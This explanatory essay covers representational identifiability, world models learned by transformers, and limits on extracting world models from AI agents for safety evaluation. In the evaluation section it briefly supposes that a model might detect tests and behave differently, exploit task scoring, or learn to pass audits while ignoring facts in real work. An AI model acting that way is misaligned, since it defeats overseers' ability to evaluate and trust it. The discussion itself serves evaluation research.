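The usual training loss is the average of −ln q(y|x) over the observed labels, where q(y|x) is the probability the model gives label y for input x. If the data come from a distribution p, the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, so this divergence is the performance gap.

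Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the exact theorem has no approximate version when closeness is measured by this gap. They constructed two models in which every unembedding is a vector of length ρ, and each input's embedding is closest in direction to the vector for its correct label. The second model assigns the same vectors to different labels, and the embeddings of each label's inputs move with it. Both models favour the same label for every input. As ρ grows, they become more confident and their predictions converge, but their embeddings do not change.

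Nielsen and colleagues measured the similarity of the embeddings by their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map relates them exactly:

| Arrow length ρ | KL divergence | Similarity of embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The loss misses the difference because it gives little weight to rare outcomes. Suppose a classifier is almost certain that a picture shows a truck, and gives "horse" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion. Swapping the last two probabilities changes each of their logits by 6.9, but the KL divergence is only

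(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁹) × ln 1000 ≈ 0.000007.

The proof of the exact theorem relies on every ratio of label probabilities, even between unlikely labels. When horse and ship are both unlikely, the ratio of their probabilities barely affects the loss, so the model's representation can place trucks near either horses or ships.

When each input in the data has only one label, the loss can approach zero but never reach it, because certainty would require infinite logits. No optimal model exists, so the exact theorem doesn't apply. Nielsen and colleagues show that models with losses arbitrarily close to zero can have unrelated embeddings. The same failure of compactness occurs with thermostats that have unlimited gain.

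They also found a milder case in trained networks. Two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One put trucks between automobiles and ships, the other between automobiles and horses. Their embeddings had a similarity of 0.55. But neither classifier was close to optimal, and the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so this is evidence about models with nearly equal losses, not nearly equal predictions.

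### Distances that do control the representation

Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance that compares log-probabilities and takes the worst case over labels, including rare ones. If two models are within ε on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε on a scale from 0 to 1. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers have M = 2 and a distance of about 1.55, so the bound is 6.2, which is uninformative because the scale stops at 1. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar representations. Training may therefore favour similar representations even where the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

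A later theorem uses a simpler measure. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square distance between two models' lists of logits, after shifting each list to average zero. In Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the similarity of the embeddings is at least

1 − d²/(Mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions available to them. For M = 2, μ = 4 and d = 0.4, the similarity must be at least 0.98.

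The same paper shows when a small KL divergence is enough. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ for every input, then

d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

This gives a tolerant theorem with a square-root rate. Setting a minimum probability τ is equivalent to limiting the size of the embeddings and unembeddings, so it plays the same role as a limit on a controller's gain. But the constant is very large for realistic models. To guarantee a logit distance of 0.4 when τ is 0.01, the KL divergence must be below about 0.00002. A language model with 50,000 possible next tokens cannot have a τ above 1/50,000, and even at that value the KL divergence would have to be below 0.000000007. No proof could improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors.

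Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference between the two measures by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Some students learned to match the teacher's probabilities, by minimizing KL divergence, and others its logits:

| Data | Student matches | Student's accuracy | Similarity to teacher's embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 7 labels | Probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 |
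| Artificial, 7 labels | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Logits | 49.3% | 0.76 |

In a third experiment, with images of birds, a linear formula could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's embeddings. The same kind of formula did little better than chance on the embeddings of students that matched probabilities. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because these students also imitated the teacher less closely. On both the artificial data and the birds, their KL divergence, the measure they were trained to minimise, was higher than that of students that matched logits.

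Other tolerant identifiability theorems from 2026 have similar limits. *InfluenceField* (2026) bounds the error in a learned matrix of causal influences by a constant times the square root of the loss, but the bound applies only below a loss threshold that none of the paper's trained models reached. *Beyond ICA* (2026) shows that models that generate nearly the same data from hidden variables must do so in nearly the same way, up to a rotation. This result holds only for models that satisfy the theorem's conditions with a margin, and the theorem gives no explicit rate. In one family of examples, telling the true model from a rival took 29 samples when the margin was 0.64 and 29,211 when it was 0.02. For questions with discrete answers, *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) gives conditions under which any loss below a fixed threshold guarantees exact agreement.

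### Rare inputs

The loss also gives little weight to rare inputs. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows this for language models. It starts with a model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, then changes the model's answers only after certain long prompts made of such examples. The altered model fails the task, but any particular long prompt is so improbable that the KL divergence between the two models tends to zero as the prompts get longer.

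They also trained a network on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it prompts that broke the pattern, such as "abaa". It still balanced the a's and b's 43.7 per cent of the time. Two other networks, trained further on such prompts with helpful or misleading examples, reached the same test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

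In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the correct structure is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn of a taxi ride from its origin, destination and previous turns.

They first proved that if a model gives positive probability to all the legal next turns and no others after every legal route, then the routes it can generate are exactly those on the map. Being right about nearly all next turns is not enough, as they showed with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks a column at random represents nothing about the board, but in more than 99 per cent of positions no column is full, so its move is certain to be legal.

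The trained networks scored almost perfectly on next turns but did much worse on other tests. In one, two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. In another, random legal detours replace some of the network's chosen turns:

| | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
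| Score for accepting the same continuations | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid rides, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid rides, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's rides. It had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. A map drawn from correct rides, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's world model was incoherent.

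The shortest-path network could fail after a detour even if it fit its training rides perfectly, because those rides contained no random detours and so left its behaviour after one undetermined. The network trained on random walks is the better test of what a nearly perfect fit implies, because random walks include many kinds of routes.

### A faithful map behind incoherent routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and concluded instead that the network contains an accurate map and uses it. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90 per cent of the time. When they edited the activity to move the taxi's encoded position next to its destination, the network chose the right turn for the new position in more than half of the trials for 94 per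 cent of intersections.

They trace the illegal turns to the network losing track of its position. The rides used to draw the implied map had destinations a median of 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. After 60 or more moves, with at least 20 still to go, the network's signal for its current position weakens, and signals for other intersections can mask it. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of training and 5.4 per cent of the test. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

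The continuation test was misleading too. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and the network correctly placed both routes in every pair at the same intersection. It still failed the test on 94 pairs because the continuations led into the unfamiliar situations where it loses track of its location.

By contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections, by the same 90 per cent standard, in a network trained on shortest paths, and 17.1 per cent in another whose training paths were the shortest under slightly altered street lengths. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on next turns whether its internal map is accurate or poor, although the networks compared here learned from different data.

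Better routes do not imply a better internal map either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the taxi experiment with narrower networks and keeps the test rides within the range of the training rides. Beckmann and colleagues gave such narrower networks the original, longer rides. The networks made illegal turns on about 3 per cent of these rides, compared with 8.5 per cent for the wider network, but their internal maps were similar in quality.

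### Planets and board games

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks by training them further on a small new task and seeing how they generalized. One network predicted the positions of simulated planets with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The formulas that best described its answers did not resemble Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next.

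This is good evidence that accurate prediction need not produce a representation from which Newton's law is easy to learn, but weaker evidence about what the network had stored. Although the force on a planet depends on its mass, a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so even a perfect predictor of paths might not encode mass. Reizinger and colleagues point out that two networks with identical predictions can respond differently to further training, so a performance gap of zero would not determine the result of such a test.

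Vafa and colleagues found a more specific pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one. The network had kept the distinctions that mattered for its original task, much as a nearly optimal agent can merge histories that call for the same bets.

The random-walk taxi network also gives similar representations to intersections with the same legal turns, but it can still distinguish them. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network of this kind through training and found that it learned which turns were legal before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections.

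## What could these theorems establish about today's most capable AI models?

These theorems could establish a fair amount about a model in a small environment that testers can reset, but at present they establish almost nothing about a model in open-ended use. To infer a world model from a test score, an evaluator must know how well the best possible agent would do, test the right goals to a sufficient depth, and work with a fixed set of states. The model must also behave in use as it does in the test. Most evaluations of current models serve other purposes and meet few of these conditions.

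### The conditions and the current evidence

The best-known figures for success on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

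A time horizon doesn't translate into a goal depth. A week-long task might have 20 sub-goals or 2,000, and few such tasks require repeating the same uncertain step 50 times, as the goals in the world-model theorems do. The time a task takes humans also isn't a uniform measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

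The best achievable performance is usually unknown, but this matters less when a model succeeds often. No agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so a model that achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time has a failure rate of at most 0.2 relative to the best possible agent. If it succeeds only 5 per cent of the time, its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 0.95. The failure rate is even harder to bound for tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Nobody knows how often the best possible agent would produce an evaluation that the staff found useful.

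The requirement of a fixed set of states is also hard to meet outside a test. When a model works on a live computer system, other people edit files and vendors update software. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, but some actions, such as sending a payment, cannot be undone. A test copy that resets itself solves this problem, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that real environments may be hard to reset. The extension in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* allows for states the agent cannot see, provided the goals refer to them.

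Performance in tests can also differ greatly from performance in use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80 per cent of the time, as extrapolated from benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google report about their own internal work. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Much of this gap may come from differences between the tasks, so the gap isn't evidence that the models act differently when tested.

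However, a model that detects a test could act differently during it, and an outsider would then extract a world model from choices the model makes only in tests. If its behaviour in use differs on 5 per cent of goals, its average regret can rise by up to 0.05, while its worst-case failure rate can rise to 1. The diagnostic goals are also easy to detect, because real users would hardly ever ask for at most 25 successes in 50 tries.

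### A model that completes 80 per cent of its workflows

Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of its attempts at 100 long workflows in an office system. This score is compatible with very different failure rates. The last column below is for a transition probability of one half and assumes the workflows include the diagnostic goals at a depth of 101.

| How the 80 per cent arises | Worst failure rate | Error allowed by the bound of Richens and colleagues |
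|---|---|---|
| The model completes every workflow 80% of the time, and a perfect agent always would | 0.2 | 0.079 |
| It always completes 80 workflows and never the other 20, which no agent could complete | 0 | 0.071 |
| It always completes 80 workflows and never the other 20, which a perfect agent would complete | 1 | No limit |

Running each workflow several times would separate the first case from the other two. To tell those two apart, the evaluator has to find out whether any agent could complete the 20 failed workflows. If a person or another model completes one of them, that workflow is possible, but if everyone who tries it fails, the evaluator still doesn't know whether it is.

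In the third case the average regret is 0.2, so Nayebi's average-regret theorem still applies. However, its upper bound on the average error is above 0.2 at every depth, and in an environment with at least five states, even estimating every transition probability as zero satisfies that bound.

This assumes that the suite contains the right goals, which is unlikely. Suppose one workflow includes an upload that sometimes fails, and the model retries until it works. The model completes the workflow whether the upload fails 3 per cent of the time or 60 per cent, so even a perfect score would show only that the upload can succeed. The workflow can reveal the failure rate only if it includes a decision that depends on that rate, such as whether to keep trying or to ask a colleague to deliver the file by hand.

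Even a suite of only diagnostic goals would need careful scoring. With 50 tries and a success probability of one half, the best bet on whether there will be at most 25 successes or more than 25 wins only 56 per cent of the time. A model that makes the wrong bet still wins 44 per cent of the time, about 80 per cent of the best possible rate.

A theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* seems better suited to this case because it allows a model to fail badly on some goals. Suppose that on each goal, the model has an 80 per cent chance of coming within 0.1 of the best possible success rate. The theorem then implies that, with a probability of at least 94 per cent, an extracted transition probability is within 0.26 of the true value at a depth of 100 and within 0.04 at a depth of 1,000.

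But this theorem assumes that the model's failures on different goals are independent. A model that estimates a probability as 0.6 when it is 0.5 bets wrongly at almost every threshold in between, so these failures occur together. The assumption therefore excludes the kind of failure that a wrong estimate causes, which is the kind an evaluator most wants to detect.

### What the questions would cost

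To extract a world model, an outsider needs only the AI model's first choice for each goal, so nobody has to carry out the 50 tries. Nayebi notes that the number of diagnostic goals grows in proportion to the depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. With 50 tries, there are 51 thresholds for each combination of state, action and next state.

If the model is deterministic, the outsider can start with the middle threshold and repeatedly halve the range in which the switch must lie. This always finds a place where the model switches from red to green, which is all the proof requires. The search takes six questions instead of 51, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the depth.

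| Environment | Questions at every threshold | Questions with halving |
|---|---|---|
| 20 states, 5 actions | 102,000 | 12,000 |
| Expenses system with 30 screens and 10 actions | 459,000 | 54,000 |
| Program with 20 on/off settings (about a million states) and 10 actions | 560 trillion | 66 trillion |

At 100 answers a second, the 54,000 questions about the expenses system would take nine minutes, and the 66 trillion questions about the program would take about 21,000 years. A language model that answers partly at random would have to be asked each question many times.

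The outsider needs even fewer questions if every action has a single certain result, as in much office software. The outsider can ask the model to bet on whether an action leads to one of 15 screens or one of the other 15, and keep halving the group that contains the answer. Five questions identify the next screen out of 30, so 1,500 questions cover the whole expenses system. The model's failure rate only has to be below 1, because one of the two alternatives is always impossible.

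These questions show what the model's choices imply, but the guarantee of accuracy depends on the model's competence, which they don't test. To check competence for a single threshold, an evaluator might run the goal 100 times, which means 5,000 tries of the transition. The evaluator could then estimate the transition probability directly from those tries, with a standard error of about 0.007, whereas the bound for a failure rate of 0.2 allows an error of 0.079.

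The strongest objection to using the theorems for discovery is that they can't support extraction where it would be most valuable, for actions that nobody can safely try, such as deleting a live database. Nobody can measure the agent's competence at those actions, and the theorem doesn't cover them because they are irreversible.

### Recoverable, present or used

An outsider may be able to recover a world model from an agent's behaviour, or find one in its activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs), but this would not by itself show that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues prove only that a competent agent's policy encodes a world model. They add that its activations must therefore encode one too, since the policy is a function of the activations.

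That is true only in a weak sense. Each diagnostic question has two possible answers, so the activations behind an answer need to carry only one bit about the transition. Recovering the full set of probabilities may take thousands of questions. A language-model agent can also use information stored outside its network, such as a log file in which it counts past successes. The whole system would then encode the world model, and researchers who search only the network might not find it.

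Conversely, an agent can have a good model and still perform badly. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), agents in a four-room navigation task had exactly correct world models but earned an average return of 0.049, compared with an optimum of 0.639. They performed badly because they tracked their own position poorly and planned too little. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can miss what such agents know, and that looking inside the network may reveal it.

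To show that an agent uses a model, researchers usually edit its activations and check whether its choices change to match, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network. Richens and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular, because assuming that an agent adapts well to such edits is close to assuming that it has a causal model. The warning applies when researchers assume that the agent will adapt, but an experiment can test whether it does.

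How much these distinctions matter depends on the evaluator's purpose. Checking whether a plan is safe requires an accurate model of the environment, whether or not the agent uses it. To predict what the agent will do, the evaluator needs the model the agent acts on, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers this model if the agent acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs. The evaluator then doesn't need to know the best achievable performance in the real environment, but has to assume, rather than prove, that the agent has a world model.

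### Checking plans

The main argument for optimism comes from Richens and colleagues. Several proposals for AI safety need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it acts, but capable agents may soon work in environments that people cannot model themselves. The more capable the agent, the more accurate the model an outsider can extract from it, especially if it can pursue long goals. Problems such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) also become important when agents can pursue such goals. The extraction procedure doesn't require access to the network's weights, and in a small test environment it worked even for agents that failed completely at some goals.

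But the extracted model may be too coarse for this purpose. Suppose each of a plan's 20 steps has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, so the whole plan has an 18 per cent chance. Even if the agent is optimal, 50 tries are too few to reveal such a rare event, so the outsider's estimate for each step is zero and the plan appears perfectly safe. The outsider would need goals with about 12,000 tries, and so a depth of about 25,000, to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 percentage points of the true 1 per cent from an agent with a failure rate of 0.2.

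The outsider also needs a list of the environment's states to write the goals, and the theorem assumes the outsider already has one. Making this list is easy for an expenses system, but it may be the hardest part of the work when people don't understand the environment.

### Certifying single steps and eliciting forecasts

Lu and colleagues propose to certify only the transitions that matter most. They point out that success on a web task often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. Their algorithm starts from a known probability, so it checks only whether the agent's choices agree with that probability. Testing the form directly would not show whether they agree.

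They call this a scoped audit because it covers only transitions that someone can verify in a trusted test environment. If a transition fails the audit, the reason may be unclear, since bad planning and a false belief can produce the same choices. They also suggest training agents to expand the set of certified transitions. An agent trained this way might learn to answer the audit's questions well but still ignore the same facts in its ordinary work.

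The theorems can be more useful for finding faults than for certifying competence. Suppose an upload succeeds half the time according to server logs, but a model's choices at a depth of 101 imply a success rate of 70 per cent. Applied in reverse, the bound of Richens and colleagues then implies that the model fails at least 87.5 per cent of the time on at least one of the goals. An evaluator can reach this conclusion from six questions and the logs, without having the model attempt any of the goals or knowing anything else about its competence.

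For agents in open-ended settings, Nayebi suggests the bets against lotteries, which require no assumptions about how the environment changes. A coding agent, for example, could bet on whether its program will pass a hidden test. Recovering the full rules by which the agent's predictions should change is more ambitious, and Nayebi considers it practical only in restricted workflows that evaluators can reset.

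The guarantee for these bets depends on the agent's average regret, which evaluators can estimate only by settling many similar bets. They could just as well ask the agent for probabilities and compare those with the outcomes. Bets have an advantage if an agent's choices don't match its statements, but they reveal its beliefs only if it is trying to win.

### Experiments with language models

The closest attempt to apply a world-model theorem to language models is in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. The researchers asked a language model to predict the results of moving coloured blocks on a simulated table. A planner considered either every possible action or only those the language model had listed as feasible. With five blocks, the planner's average reward was 0.79 when it considered every action and 1.56 when it considered only the listed ones. With seven blocks,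 the rewards were −0.84 and 0.21. Each figure is an average of only four runs.

These results suggest that a language model's predictions are more useful for planning when the planner considers fewer actions. They don't test the theorem, because the researchers asked the model for its predictions directly instead of extracting them from its choices between goals.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, cites Richens and colleagues' theorem as a reason to regard world models as necessary, but it describes a different way to obtain one. The team trained language models to predict what software will do next, using more than 10 million records of interactions with command lines, websites, phones and other software. One model, for example, predicts that a script will run out of memory and what error message will appear. The team compares such predictions with what the real software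 did, so it can estimate their accuracy without relying on any agent's competence. For checking plans in software that people can record, this is more direct than extracting a world model from an agent's choices.
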